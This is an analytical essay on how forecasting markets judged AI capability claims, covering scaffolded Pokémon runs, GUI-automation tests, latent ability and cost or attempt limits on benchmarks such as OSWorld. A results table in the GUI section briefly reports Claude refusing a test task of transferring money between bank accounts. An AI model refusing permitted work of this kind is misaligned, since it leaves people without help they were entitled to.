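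"Twice as bad" and "100x" are hard to compare because neither has a unit. Suppose an agent needs 10,000 moves to cross a cave without help, 9,500 with a pathfinder and 5,000 with a map. The map saves ten times as many moves as the pathfinder. But if the agent can cross the next area only with the map, the pathfinder contributes nothing there and the ratio is undefined. The comparison also depends on the model, because a tool that Claude hardly used could not have helped it much.

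The map probably helped well over twice as much as the pathfinder, judging by how little Gemini lost without screenshots. However, Sketchy had written only that such help would "maybe start to not count", which did not rule out accepting it. Bradshaw had suggested that Claude might get through the Safari Zone by writing down where it had been, and a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, did so using its own notes. MrCheeze may have been right about the models of mid-2025, but not every language model would need the map.

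### Two fixes and a YES

Bradshaw also reported two changes that Zhang had made since the second run began:

1. When a route led Gemini into a moving character, the scaffold now waited for the character to move instead of bumping into it.
2. The scaffold had treated trees that Gemini could cut down as impassable if Gemini had put the item that teaches the cutting move into storage. Zhang corrected this.

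Zhang regarded the first as a way to save time and the second as a bug fix. Both changes came mid-run, so the *Gemini 2.5* report is not quite accurate when it describes this scaffold as "fixed". A rule against all mid-run changes would have disqualified the run, but Sketchy's rule was looser, and neither change told Gemini how to get past an obstacle in the game.

One test of such a fix is whether it gives the agent anything the scaffold was not already meant to provide. The tree correction passes because the map was always meant to show where Gemini could walk. The boulder helper would fail because nothing in the original scaffold was meant to solve boulder puzzles. But even a correction can rescue a run if the error was keeping the agent stuck, so developers should record when they made each fix and what the agent was doing at the time.

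Sketchy checked that Zhang had made no further changes and resolved the market YES on June 10. Sketchy accepted that some people would consider the map too much help but believed that the run was "sufficiently driven by Gemini". A trader had also argued that Sketchy could not fairly reverse the June 4 ruling because people had since bet based on it. This was a good reason to resolve YES, but it was unrelated to how much the map helped.

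### Two other markets

Steve Sokolowski's market on Red and Blue, *Before which date at midnight EDT in 2025 will any model conquer...* (2025), had a separate answer for each of 20 dates. Sokolowski would disqualify a run if a person pressed the game's buttons or told the model to take a specific action. Developers could change prompts during the run, for example to have the model use eight memory files instead of four. These rules permit most of what Zhang did in the first run, and arguably the boulder helper too, because it was a copy of Gemini with a new prompt.

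The Lift Key hint was a bigger problem. The key operates an elevator in an enemy hideout, and Zhang had told Gemini it needed to talk to a certain enemy twice to get the key. He called this the only exception to his policy of giving no specific hints, and blamed a bug that the game's makers fixed in Pokémon Yellow. A trader, lemon10, asked whether the hint invalidated the run. Sokolowski thought it was "a really fine line", because a person who didn't know about the bug might never have got past that point either. He asked what other traders thought.

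The hint looks disqualifying under the wording of the rule. "Talk to him twice" gives the agent a specific action and leaves it nothing to work out, unlike a hint such as "look at how you handle refunds". Sokolowski's point about human players would be a good reason to allow the hint in a comparison between Gemini and a person, but his rule made no such comparison. The first run finished on May 2 and the second in June, so the four answers from May 8 to May 31 depended on whether the first run counted.

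Braydon Dymm created the market *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* His rules required autonomous play with no human assistance beyond "initial prompting, scaffolding (tool-use allowed) and setup", and set no limit on what the scaffold could do. Dymm resolved the market YES on June 12. Gemini had played Blue, so a very literal trader could have objected, although a commenter also reported that OpenAI's o3 had beaten Red.

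The table compares the three markets' rules. Sketchy ruled on both runs, but the entries for the other two markets are interpretations of their wording.

| | Sketchy | Sokolowski | Dymm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-run changes by people | General improvements only | New prompts and settings, but no specific instructions | Not allowed |
| Task-specific prompts written beforehand | Allowed | No stated limit | Allowed |
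| Ordinary code | Less than about twice the help of Claude's pathfinder | No stated limit | No stated limit |
| Gemini's first run | Refused | Doubtful because of the Lift Key | Does not qualify |
| Gemini's second run | Accepted | Qualifies if the two fixes count as settings | Qualifies if the two fixes are overlooked and Blue counts as Red |

### What a developer can store up before a run

A rule that people can't change the scaffold once the run starts is fairly easy to check, since anyone with access to the files can compare them before and after. It also prevents live rescues, in which the timing of the help itself gives the model information, as it did with "are you sure?"

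But the developer can wait and add help before the next run. Zhang had watched Gemini play for 813 hours, and the second scaffold contained what he had learned. If the rule had restricted only the timing of help, he could even have put the Lift Key fact in the opening prompt. Because Sketchy allowed unlimited attempts, a developer could also restart after every failure and add one more piece of advice. The final run would need no interventions because the scaffold would already cover every obstacle that had stopped the earlier ones.

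Read literally, Sketchy's permission for knowledge files would have covered a complete walkthrough of the game. Zhang had considered giving Gemini an outside walkthrough early on but decided against it to keep the experiment fair. A commenter on Dymm's market imagined a more extreme case, an "AI" that reads the game's random seed from memory and looks up which of 256 prepared lists of button presses will win. Such a program could satisfy a rule that allows any scaffold fixed in advance, even though it would not need a language model to play.

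*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a scaffold saved from an earlier run can help. In its system, the model starts with very little and regularly rewrites its prompt, notes, helpers and code as it plays. In Pokémon Red, agents that began with a saved scaffold and kept revising it reached every milestone with fewer button presses than agents that began from scratch. The model had developed that scaffold itself, but advice from a person who has watched earlier runs could presumably help later runs in the same way.

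This system also shows why a ban on mid-run changes needs to specify whose changes it covers. The scaffold changed throughout each run, but no person changed it, and disqualifying the agent for that would penalise it for learning. Zhang had moved in this direction in later Gemini runs on other Pokémon games, completed in August and November 2025. He replaced the helpers he had written with tools that let Gemini make its own, and it built route-finders and battle planners during play. People watching the stream still edited the main prompt during these runs.

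Criteria could address help stored in the scaffold by requiring the developer to stop changing it and then try it on a game the developer has not used for testing. A notebook would be just as useful in the new game, but advice about boulders in Victory Road would probably be useless. A question only about Pokémon Blue could instead require the developer to publish the scaffold, so that traders could at least see how much information about the game it already contained.

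### Whether the model makes the decisions

Sketchy accepted the boulder helper partly because "it's still LLMs making the decisions here", but would have treated a conventional puzzle-solving program differently. The distinction makes sense, because a helper's ability is limited by the model it is made from. The *Gemini 2.5* report compared different Gemini models in the same scaffold, and the smaller 2.5 Flash progressed much more slowly than 2.5 Pro and often failed to find even simple paths. If a much weaker model did just as well in some scaffold, the scaffold would probably explain most of its success, as it would for the imaginary program with 256 lists of button presses, which would win with any model.

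The map is a harder case because a model can make every decision and still get a great deal of help. The map's code recorded where Gemini had been and calculated where it could go next, which is a large part of finding the way through a maze, but it did not select Gemini's destination. The prompt also told Gemini to explore. Suppose Gemini has visited 38 of 40 reachable tiles. An agent told to explore still has to choose between the other two, but the code has done most of the narrowing from 40 tiles to two.

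Zhang's defence was that people naturally build mental maps while they play, and the models of the time could not. That is a reasonable defence if the question is whether Gemini can plan and reason once it has the relevant facts, but less convincing if it is whether Gemini can play Pokémon, because remembering where you have been is part of playing.

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes another difficult case, from a competition on Pokémon Emerald. The winning team had a language model divide the route into smaller goals and write a script for each, then trained neural networks to imitate these scripts and improve on them. The networks played the game and reached the end of the route, the first gym, in just over 40 minutes. The language model had made many decisions before the run but none during it. A forecasting question that requires "the model" to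 make the decisions would therefore need to specify which model and when.

### Later runs with less help

In the same competition, the models available by early 2026 made effectively no progress in Emerald without a scaffold. In general-purpose coding scaffolds such as Claude Code, they lost track of where they were, but they reached the first gym in a scaffold built for the game.

Two months later, *Continual Harness* reported rather different results. Its minimal scaffold supplied screenshots, a text map of the visible area, buttons and a general prompt. With the strongest of three Gemini 3 models, it reached a median of 98% of the milestones in a longer section of Emerald for about $215. The self-revising scaffold reached 100% for about $130. With the weakest model, the minimal scaffold reached 20% and the self-revising versions only 3% to 13%, so extra scaffolding can lower the performance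 of a model that can't use it.

The two results are compatible because "no scaffold" in the competition meant that the model was called without a memory or map, in a game that kept running while it generated each response. Even the minimal scaffold in *Continual Harness* described nearby tiles in words. A market that allowed only "minimal scaffolding" would need a rule on whether this kind of text map is allowed.

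Claude progressed more slowly, in a scaffold that gave less help than Zhang's had in 2025. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road and got stuck there. Opus 4.5 couldn't see the switches, and Opus 4.6 had great trouble recognising them. Opus 4.7 finished Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps, according to Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026). Cotra had tied one of her forecasts to Claude's scaffold.

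That scaffold had changed too. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that the scaffold's developer, David Hershey of Anthropic, had added tools for zooming in and saving screenshots, and let Claude press more buttons per turn. But recent versions no longer included some hints about reading the screen, or a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's play. Nobody had tried the older models in the new scaffold, so it is unknown how much each change contributed. Better vision probably mattered most, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in.

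A later Gemini model had already finished Pokémon Blue around March 2026 without the minimap, the ready-made helpers for pathfinding and boulder puzzles, or the calculated list of passable tiles. It could still write its own Python programs to find routes.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone. No model has finished a game with a thinner scaffold. Anthropic did not publish the scaffold, the number of steps or the number of attempts. Qingze Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a comparable scaffold, which Hu built in about 800 lines of code. Each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, which cost $65.40, and Hu stopped the run at 2,000 decisions.

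In August, Hu (2026) gave the model even less advice in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* and found that it progressed faster than it had in FireRed. Both tests stopped at 2,000 decisions, so they support Anthropic's account of the early game but do not independently confirm a full playthrough.

Hu's prompt told Fable 5 not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but the model's written reasoning showed that it did. Just after choosing its first creature, it correctly expected its rival to pick Charmander and start a battle. It also wrote down an errand, including which city to visit and whom to talk to, 141 turns before the game gave it the parcel for that errand. A developer can leave a walkthrough out of the scaffold, but the model may have read several during training. Sketchy's ban on training specifically for Pokémon probably would not exclude this, because the walkthroughs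 would have been a tiny part of a very general training set.

By October 2026, models from several companies could reach the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 all did so, although Opus 5 took about four times as long as the human record and Grok 4.6 took nearly twelve times as long. Kimi K3 did not reach the badge.

Gemini's win in 2025 therefore seems to have depended heavily on its scaffold. When *Research Notes* compared Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in substantially the same scaffold, the experimenter was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better, except that it could perhaps see a tree that Claude could not. At the time, Claude was stuck in an early cave on its public stream and had gone back to the start more than 100 times. Nobody ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through the whole game without the map, so we cannot be certain that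 it would have failed. But the first known Gemini win without the map came about nine months after Sketchy's market resolved, and Fable 5's win from screenshots alone came about a year after. If Sketchy had ruled out the map, the market would probably have resolved NO at the end of 2025.

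## Whether an ability counts before anyone has built a system that shows it

The Pokémon disputes were about runs that had happened. In other markets, nobody had completed the task by the deadline, but some traders believed an existing model could have done it if somebody had built the right scaffold. Whether that should be enough for a YES depends on the criteria.

### Ability, system and demonstration

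Suppose a question has the title "Will AI be able to write a working receipts program by 2028?" Its criteria could require any of these:

- an ability, meaning that a model exists which could write the program if somebody spent a reasonable amount of time on a scaffold;
- a system, meaning that somebody has already put together a model and scaffold that can write the program, even if nobody has asked it to;
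- a demonstration, meaning that an agent has written the program in a documented run.

A demonstration requires a working system, which can be built only if the ability exists. A forecaster could therefore sensibly give 85% for the ability, 60% for the system and 40% for the demonstration. Three people who agreed on these probabilities but had read only the question's title could still enter three different forecasts, because each could interpret the title differently.

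Some criteria accept more than one kind of evidence. The Manifold market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* can resolve on a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that an existing system can meet the criteria, or a committee's majority vote. For the developers' statement to count, the system must exist but need not be demonstrated publicly. Another market, *Will a consumer-grade autonomous AI be released by an established tech firm*, required a finished product before 2025 that consumers could use without "retooling", and open-source demos did not count. That market resolved NO.

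### The blindfold test

A Manifold user called singer created *Will AI automate GUIs by end of 2024?* (2024). A GUI, or graphical user interface, consists of the windows, buttons and menus that people click on. singer expected AI to become able to use any GUI about as well as a human, but chose a specific test. On the day after 2024 ended, singer would wear a blindfold and use only voice commands to direct an AI agent to resolve this same market YES. If that took more than 30 minutes, the market would resolve NO. The agent had to open a browser and log in to Manifold on its own. If singer couldn't access a suitable agent, another user could give the demonstration under the same restrictions.

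The blindfold was a good way to limit human help, because singer could talk to the agent throughout the run but could not see when it missed a button, and so could not tell it to click further left.

In October 2024, Anthropic released its Computer Use Demo, in which Claude operates a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. It had no voice interface. About two days before resolving the market, singer told traders it would resolve NO unless somebody could suggest an agent with a voice interface that did not need custom code. singer had expected a voice-driven version of the demo by then but did not know of one. They had also tried to use the demo to resolve a Manifold market, but it crashed on rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends requests faster than the provider allows.

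The original terms did not mention custom code, and this rule appeared only after the deadline. singer admitted that the rule was "frankly ad-hoc", but said that spending four or five hours on a rigged demonstration for this one market "wouldn't prove anything".

Whether that is right depends on what the custom code would have done. A program that transcribed speech for Claude would not have done any of the clicking. Code that retried after a rate-limit error would have been useful for almost any task. But a script that stored the positions of Manifold's login and YES buttons could have resolved the market with hardly any AI, much like a scaffold built for one game. A rule that allowed general tools but excluded anything specific to Manifold would have kept the test meaningful without making it depend on whether a company had released a voice product.

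One trader proposed getting round the problem by having an existing computer-use package set up its own voice control. singer replied that it was too late to create a new system, and regretted having emphasised voice. A trader called Topology then found two projects online. One was a voice-controlled computer-use program from Hume AI, which singer could not get to work. The other, Open Interface, needed a button press after each spoken command, and singer excluded it under the rule on custom code. So some kind of voice-driven system apparently existed before the market resolved, but nobody had shown that it could pass the test.

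singer resolved the market NO on January 4, 2025, and disliked doing so because the main bottleneck was "just my interface to the AI". Someone could probably add voice to Claude's demo and improve it until it worked, singer wrote, and any trader who had understood the market that way could ask for a refund. This worked like a private annulment for people who had bet on the ability, while the ruling stood for everyone else. It was generous, but singer had no way to check how a trader had understood the market when they bought their shares.

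One trader who had bet on the ability accepted the NO, arguing that somebody with enough at stake could have added the missing scaffolding and that nobody had managed it in time. This would be a good defence of the NO if the rules had clearly allowed such scaffolding, but singer's late rule might have excluded it.

### Why Claude failed without the blindfold

Besides voice, another obstacle was the need for repeated success. In a second market, *What GUI tasks will Claude be able to do automatically before end of 2024?*, singer gave Claude five tries at each of seven tasks and required at least four successes.

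| Task | Ruling | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exit the text editor vim | YES | Claude did this very easily. |
| See which browser tabs are open | YES | Claude did this very easily, after singer reduced the tabs to five to fit a tiny screen. |
| Send an email | YES | Claude kept putting the title in the recipient field but usually corrected it, and succeeded four times out of five. |
| Resolve a Manifold question | NO | Rate-limit errors stopped it before it logged in. |
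| Find this market and download its banner | NO | Rate-limit errors stopped it more than once. |
| Transfer money between bank accounts | NO | Claude refused. |
| Drag a file to another folder | NO | Claude apparently had no way to drag with the mouse. |

The four failures are different kinds of evidence about Claude's ability. A developer could probably have fixed the rate-limit errors with a little code or a higher limit, and might have added a dragging function too. The refusal shows only that Claude would not transfer the money. Even so, a resolver could not simply change these rulings to YES. Claude never got past Manifold's login, for example, so nobody learned whether it could have found the right buttons afterwards.

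Metaculus forecasters later expected agents to be good at using computers, predicting a best score of 87.4 on the OSWorld Verified test before September 2026. If they were about right, singer's original expectation was reasonable but early. But results from newer models don't establish what the Claude of December 2024 would have done with a better scaffold.

### Four months of one engineer's time

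Jacob Pfau's Manifold market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* had a rule for ability that nobody had yet built a system to show. The market was on whether an AI system, with any amount of scaffolding, would beat the Metaculus Community Prediction before 2026. If none did, and no negative result came out in the last quarter of 2025, Pfau would settle the market at his own probability that it could be done.

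He defined this more precisely after giving traders a week to object. The credence would be about whether one engineer, working for four months, could fine-tune and scaffold a pre-2026 AI to get a better average Brier score than the Metaculus community on all the site's yes-or-no questions. Fine-tuning means training a model further for a particular task. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with YES counted as 1 and NO as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is YES and 0.64 if it is NO.

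This defines ability much more clearly than "could in principle" does, because it limits the engineering and specifies a measure of success. It still doesn't specify the engineer's skill or computing budget.

The fallback makes the market price hard to interpret. Suppose a trader sees a 15% chance of a successful demonstration and a 15% chance of a negative result that settles the market at NO. In the remaining 70% of cases, the trader expects Pfau to settle at 70%. A YES share is then worth

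0.15 + 0.70 × 0.70 = M0.64.

The same trader would have valued the share at only M0.15 if the market had required a demonstration. One trader bought NO, commenting that the feat could be done "in principle" but might not be done in practice. Under Pfau's fallback, the feat being possible in principle is a reason to buy YES.

The market was still open on December 16, 2025, two weeks before its deadline, with a price of 51%. Because that price also reflected traders' guesses about Pfau's opinion, it did not measure how likely a demonstration was.

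The evidence for this credence was mixed. Alexander reports that general-purpose models without special forecasting scaffolds were approaching the Community Prediction by May 2026, which suggests that the models of 2025 would have needed considerable help to beat it. But the scaffold matters a lot. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which combined answers from 39 developers with the results of an autumn 2025 tournament for forecasting bots, concluded that scaffolding choices make a much larger difference when everyone is using leading models.

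Noa Nabeshima's similar market, *By which years will AI be shown to have a better log loss*, compared AI with the same community but required a result "shown" by the end of each year. Log loss is another measure of forecasting error. A trader, Martin Randall, worried that the answer for 2024 would have to change if researchers learned in 2030 that AI had been good enough in 2024. Nabeshima said it would not, because nobody would have shown it by the end of 2024. Randall then gave the example of someone in 2030 training an AI only on information from before 2024 and beating the human forecasts of 2024, which he understood would count for 2030 and not for 2024.

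Metaculus had a question on when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts, but had annulled it by June 2026.

### Any office task, with how much preparation?

The forecaster Peter Wildeford based the market *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* on a prediction by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo expected that, before 2026, large models would beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. Wildeford planned to ask people for counterexamples and judge them himself. He would normally treat Manifold users as typical workers, unless one had a skill that he wouldn't expect more than 10% of them to have.

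A trader named Martin Modrak asked whether Wildeford would require the AI to work from basically the same instructions as a person, or would allow somebody to spend a couple of months writing prompts for each family of tasks. A reply addressed his example tasks, but nobody answered his question about prompts.

The answer affects how easily people can find counterexamples. If the AI gets ordinary instructions, anyone can give it a task and see whether it fails. But if people may spend two months writing prompts for each family of tasks, a failure proves little, because a better prompt might have worked. An office with 30 families of tasks would also need five years of one person's prompt writing before the AI could take over a worker's ten-minute tasks in all of them.

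Wildeford said in advance that he would probably consider only publicly available models. He warned that the market might therefore resolve NO even if Ngo was technically right. A laboratory's unreleased model could have the ability without affecting the ruling. Wildeford resolved the market NO on January 17, 2026. The prompts may not have made much difference, since one trader had already remarked that it didn't seem close, and one good counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every task.

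Traders had the same difficulty with human ability. In *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks*, another market on Ngo's prediction, one trader thought that a typical worker could hardly add up a list of numbers in Excel, let alone analyse a dataset. Another pointed out that the prediction was about what workers "can do", not what they do. The first replied that people who don't do these things regularly lack the skill to do them well. Most could presumably learn with some practice, so a resolver who allows an AI months of preparation should consider whether the people may prepare too.

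### "Could (if it chose to!)"

A long-running Metaculus question, *When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?*, requires a system that exists, but the system need not have used the ability in question. It resolves on the date when an AI system exists that "could (if it chose to!)" carry out a request to build a general-purpose programming system that can write, from scratch, a deep-learning system for transcribing human speech. The words in brackets mean that a refusal like Claude's with the bank transfer would not stop the question from resolving.

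The question had 627 forecasters and was still open in October 2025, with an estimate of April 2028, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. But some commenters thought existing systems already met the condition. A user called fergusq set out the argument in January 2026, in the discussion under Greg_Colbourn's *AI Risk timelines* (2026):

1. Building a basic speech transcriber is not very difficult. A programmer can take public recordings with transcripts and a standard neural network design, and train the network with a script of under 100 lines.
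2. Any modern coding model can write this script.
3. A coding model can also write a program that trains another coding model, using standard data and methods.
4. Training that second model would take an enormous amount of computing power, but the condition says nothing about cost.

The third step is the weakest, because code for training a model is not yet a working programming system, and somebody would have to provide the computers. But the agent may not need to train a model. The condition requires the speech transcriber to be written "from scratch", but does not clearly require this of the programming system. An agent could perhaps build a scaffold around an existing open model, and the resulting system could then write the transcriber. On this reading, systems probably met the condition by early 2026.

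fergusq recognised that other forecasters might take "from scratch" to mean that the AI must invent a new design. The question's background supports them, because it discusses AI that designs improved versions of itself. However, fergusq pointed out that following a known design is very different from finding a better one, and Metaculus does not normally let the background change the criteria. Much of this argument could be settled by giving an agent the request and publishing the transcript. A success would be strong evidence for YES, although a failure would not show that every other system would fail.

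### The argument for counting latent ability

The reasoning behind singer's regret and Pfau's fallback can be written as an argument:

1. The purpose of the question is to measure what AI can do.
2. By the deadline, some model had all the difficult skills that the task required.
3. Only routine engineering was missing.
4. Nobody did that engineering because nobody had a good enough reason to.
5. A NO would therefore reflect a lack of interest in the task rather than a lack of ability, so the question should resolve YES or settle at a high probability.

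Purposes differ. Someone who wants early warning of dangerous abilities has good reason to care about what a model could do with a few months of work. An employer deciding whether to hire an assistant needs a system that exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky was concerned with ability when he objected to an open-source condition in a bet recorded in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

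It is also risky to infer that a model can do a whole task because it has each of the skills. If resolving a market takes 20 actions and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes all 20 without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). An agent that notices its errors, as Claude did with the email addresses, will do better, but running it is the only way to find out how often it notices them.

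The claim that only engineering is missing is even easier to exaggerate. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a personal blog essay, makes this claim about OpenAI's computer-use agent Operator and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. A Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI requires a system to learn this game in under 100 hours of play. The essay calls the remaining obstacles "pesky engineering problems" and concludes that Operator already satisfied the original intention of the requirement.

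However, the tester used a simplified game with objects that Operator could recognise, instead of Montezuma's Revenge. Operator still got stuck on a ladder because it could not see itself moving up. The tester sent four messages during the run, using the last to explain the problem and tell Operator to keep pressing "up". Operator then won. This correction supplied what Operator lacked. According to the essay, the visual and motor demands of the real game seemed far beyond Operator, so it would have needed much more than routine engineering to play that game.

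Lack of interest is a more plausible explanation for some missing demonstrations. A trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* predicted that nobody would remove school-exam questions from a model's training data just to satisfy Metaculus' criteria. How much a missing demonstration counts against an ability depends on how hard people have tried to produce one. Suppose a resolver starts out 70% confident that a model has the ability. If an able model would have had only a 10% chance of being demonstrated by the deadline, silence barely changes this:

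(0.70 × 0.10 is the chance of a demonstration, so the ability remains likely at) 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.30) = 68%.

If a large prize had given an able model a 90% chance of being demonstrated, the lack of a demonstration would lower the resolver's confidence that the ability exists from 70% to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.30), or 19%.

Counting unbuilt systems would also mean counting contrived ones. fergusq suggested that somebody could meet the criteria of the "weakly general" question by fine-tuning GPT-5 on its few tasks, even if the resulting system could do little else well. Colbourn conceded that this seemed possible already, "yet it hasn't been done". If possibility were enough, the question might have to resolve YES because of a narrow system that nobody had built. Metaculus still listed the question as open in July 2026.

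### Checking a system that nobody has built

The main objection to counting latent ability is that nobody can inspect an unbuilt system. It has no transcript, cost or failures to examine, so a resolver can only compare opinions about how it would have performed. Questions that count latent ability can also fail the Clairvoyance Test, because someone who could see the whole future would see every system that people build, but not how an engineer's four months of work would have gone if nobody hired the engineer. Pfau's market passes the test only because a clairvoyant could see which percentage Pfau eventually chooses.

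Later experiments can sometimes help show whether an older model had an ability. If a pre-2026 model remains available, an engineer could spend four months on it in 2027 and test it on questions whose answers it could not have learned in training. A success would be good evidence that the model had the ability all along, although the engineer might use techniques that nobody knew in 2025. The success of newer models is much weaker evidence. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up with people who have exceptional forecasting records, but this result is little evidence of what one engineer could have achieved with the models of 2025.

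When the engineering budget is small, it is better to build the system than to estimate whether it would work. The market had been open for most of a year, and singer thought four or five hours would be enough. If the market's terms had allowed general-purpose code from the beginning, traders who believed in the ability could have built the voice interface and tried it before the deadline. Four months of an engineer's salary is too much to spend on settling a play-money market, so with a budget that large, a credence like Pfau's is a reasonable substitute, provided that traders know they are also betting on the judge's opinion.

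## Limits on time, computing cost and number of attempts

Even after an agent has been built, whether it finishes a task can depend on how long it may work, how much it may spend on computing and how many attempts it may make.

Without a time limit, even an absurdly slow method can eventually succeed. A trader on Manifold pointed out that an "AI" could solve every problem in a contest by listing the theorems of standard mathematics one after another. The same objection applies to a faster program that searches for three days when a person gets an afternoon. A time limit alone does not cap the cost, because a company can run 10,000 copies of a model in parallel for an hour, and a cost limit alone lets a cheap agent work for a month. An agent may also fit dozens of attempts inside either limit, so the criteria need to specify who chooses which one counts. Grugett's coding market had a 30-minute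 limit, while Sketchy's Pokémon market allowed unlimited attempts.

### The AI Digest rule

The most explicit rule comes from a survey on AI progress in 2025, which the website AI Digest created with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The survey had 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). One question was about the best score that any AI system would reach by the end of 2025 on OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks such as updating a spreadsheet from images of receipts.

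The agent works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer running Linux, and a program checks whether the machine ends up in the right state. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks or the software before completed 72.4% of the tasks, taking a median of about two minutes per task. The best agent at the end of 2024 completed 24.5%.

Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* used the same rule as the survey. A system could use tools, scaffolds and any other technique while it worked, as long as it met two conditions:

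1. It had no systematic unfair advantage over the people in the comparison. For example, it could not have several outputs graded automatically, or use the internet, if they could not.
2. It used no more computing than somebody could buy with the wages of a person doing the same task to the same level.

The system also had to operate under "realistic deployment constraints". The survey's organisers could adjust or disqualify a score if the model had seen the test during training.

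### Four tries for $20

Suppose a task takes a person 30 minutes and the person earns $40 an hour. The wage is $20, so an agent that costs $5 a run can make four attempts. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@4 = 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%.

The second condition alone would allow the agent a score of 76%, but the first rules it out because in pass@4 the official grading program picks out the successful attempt. The survey did not allow pass@k on OSWorld because the paper that introduced the test implied that the students had one attempt at each task and no access to the scoring function. With four attempts and a grader, the students would probably have scored higher than 72.4% too.

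The agent can still spend its $20 on four attempts if it chooses among them itself. If it chooses at random, it succeeds 30% of the time, the same as with one attempt. If it picks a correct attempt 80% of the time when there is one, it succeeds 0.8 × 76%, or about 61%, of the time. An agent that is good at recognising its own mistakes therefore gets most of the benefit of pass@4 without breaking the rule.

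The budget for a typical OSWorld task is much less than $20. Two minutes at $40 an hour comes to $1.33, which allows about 33 cents for each of four attempts.

The survey treated repeated attempts differently on other tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, Binksmith and colleagues rejected a score of 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 because it was the best of five attempts. Software engineers do not usually have the hidden tests that identify the best attempt.

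But on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, they accepted pass@128. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 128 attempts of 30 minutes at each problem, and an automatic scoring function selected the best. This gave a score of 0.61 at an estimated cost of $1,300. The median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours, at a cost of about $1,500.

Binksmith and colleagues accepted the result because its cost was below the human cost. The first condition was probably also easier to satisfy here because the published human results included a figure for the best of eight attempts. Claude's attempts at each problem totaled 64 hours, eight times as long as the expert had, but the rule allowed this because it limits cost, not time.

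### Ten branches and one answer

In October 2025, an agent scored 70% on a revised version of OSWorld. According to *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), it was Agent S3, which the company Simular had built around GPT-5, in a setting labelled "N=10". A trader called prismatic told Manifold users that a system with this setting did not break the rule on pass@k, and gave four reasons:

- The agent's branches share a state and a plan, so they are not independent attempts.
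- They split off partway through the task, so they are not complete attempts either.
- Only one branch finishes.
- No function tells the agent which branch is correct.

prismatic thought this was equivalent to a person making one attempt after thinking through several approaches, some of which may be wrong.

The fourth reason matters most. The objection in the survey was to the use of a grader, so ten complete and independent attempts would also pass that part of the rule if the agent chose one without help. If the branches did have a grader, their shared plan would hardly matter.

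The comparison with a person thinking is weaker, because a person who imagines clicking a button doesn't find out what it does. If each branch has its own copy of the virtual machine, the agent can click the button, see the result, and abandon the copy if the result is bad. This is a large advantage when the task is to send an email or buy a ticket, but a small one when the task is to add page numbers to a document, where a person can undo a mistake. An agent that needed ten copies of the environment to buy one ticket would arguably not be working under realistic deployment constraints.

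The agent also had to meet the wage limit, but the traders did not discuss what the ten branches cost. At $40 an hour, the limit for a two-minute task would be about $1.33, or 13 cents per branch. Another trader had noticed that a paper on an agent called CoAct-1, which scored about 61%, did not report a cost in dollars, but believed that the result should qualify anyway.

One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* objected to including scores from parallel attempts at a programming test because nobody knew how many attempts the developer had made, or whether a person would have been cheaper. The poster replied that such tests measure capability, not cost. Ignoring cost is reasonable when describing what a model can do, but a resolver could not ignore it under the AI Digest rule, which makes cost a condition.

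### A test that changed during the year

In July 2025, OSWorld's developers released OSWorld-Verified, a revised version that changed most of the instructions and grading functions. A trader called JoshYou thought its scores should not count. Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the survey's questions, agreed that the question should use the original test. He planned to ask the developers for a score on that test and, if they did not provide one, to make his best guess or annul the question.

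Scores were hard to convert from one version to the other, and a resolver couldn't just subtract a few points from every new score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about 28% on the original to about 36% on the revised test, but OpenAI's computer-use agent fell from 36% to about 31% when both versions allowed 100 steps.

Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the test, also found that the developers had changed another 10% of the instructions since July, that about 10% of the tasks depended on live websites, and that about 10% had serious errors. In one task, the agent had to zoom out of a spreadsheet because the cells were too big, and the grader would have accepted a zoom of 10%, which is too small to be useful.

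Epoch AI also found that agents could do almost half of the tasks with little or no clicking, by typing commands or writing short programs. The computer science students could have written short programs too, so this apparent advantage over them is hard to call unfair.

The market resolved to the 70–80% range on January 17, 2026, after a trader reported that AI Digest's official figure was 72.5%. In its review of the survey's results, Epoch AI gives 72.6% and says this replaced an earlier figure of 66.3%. If the earlier figure had stood, traders who bet on 60–70% would have won. The final score apparently came from the revised test, although Lifland had planned to use the original.

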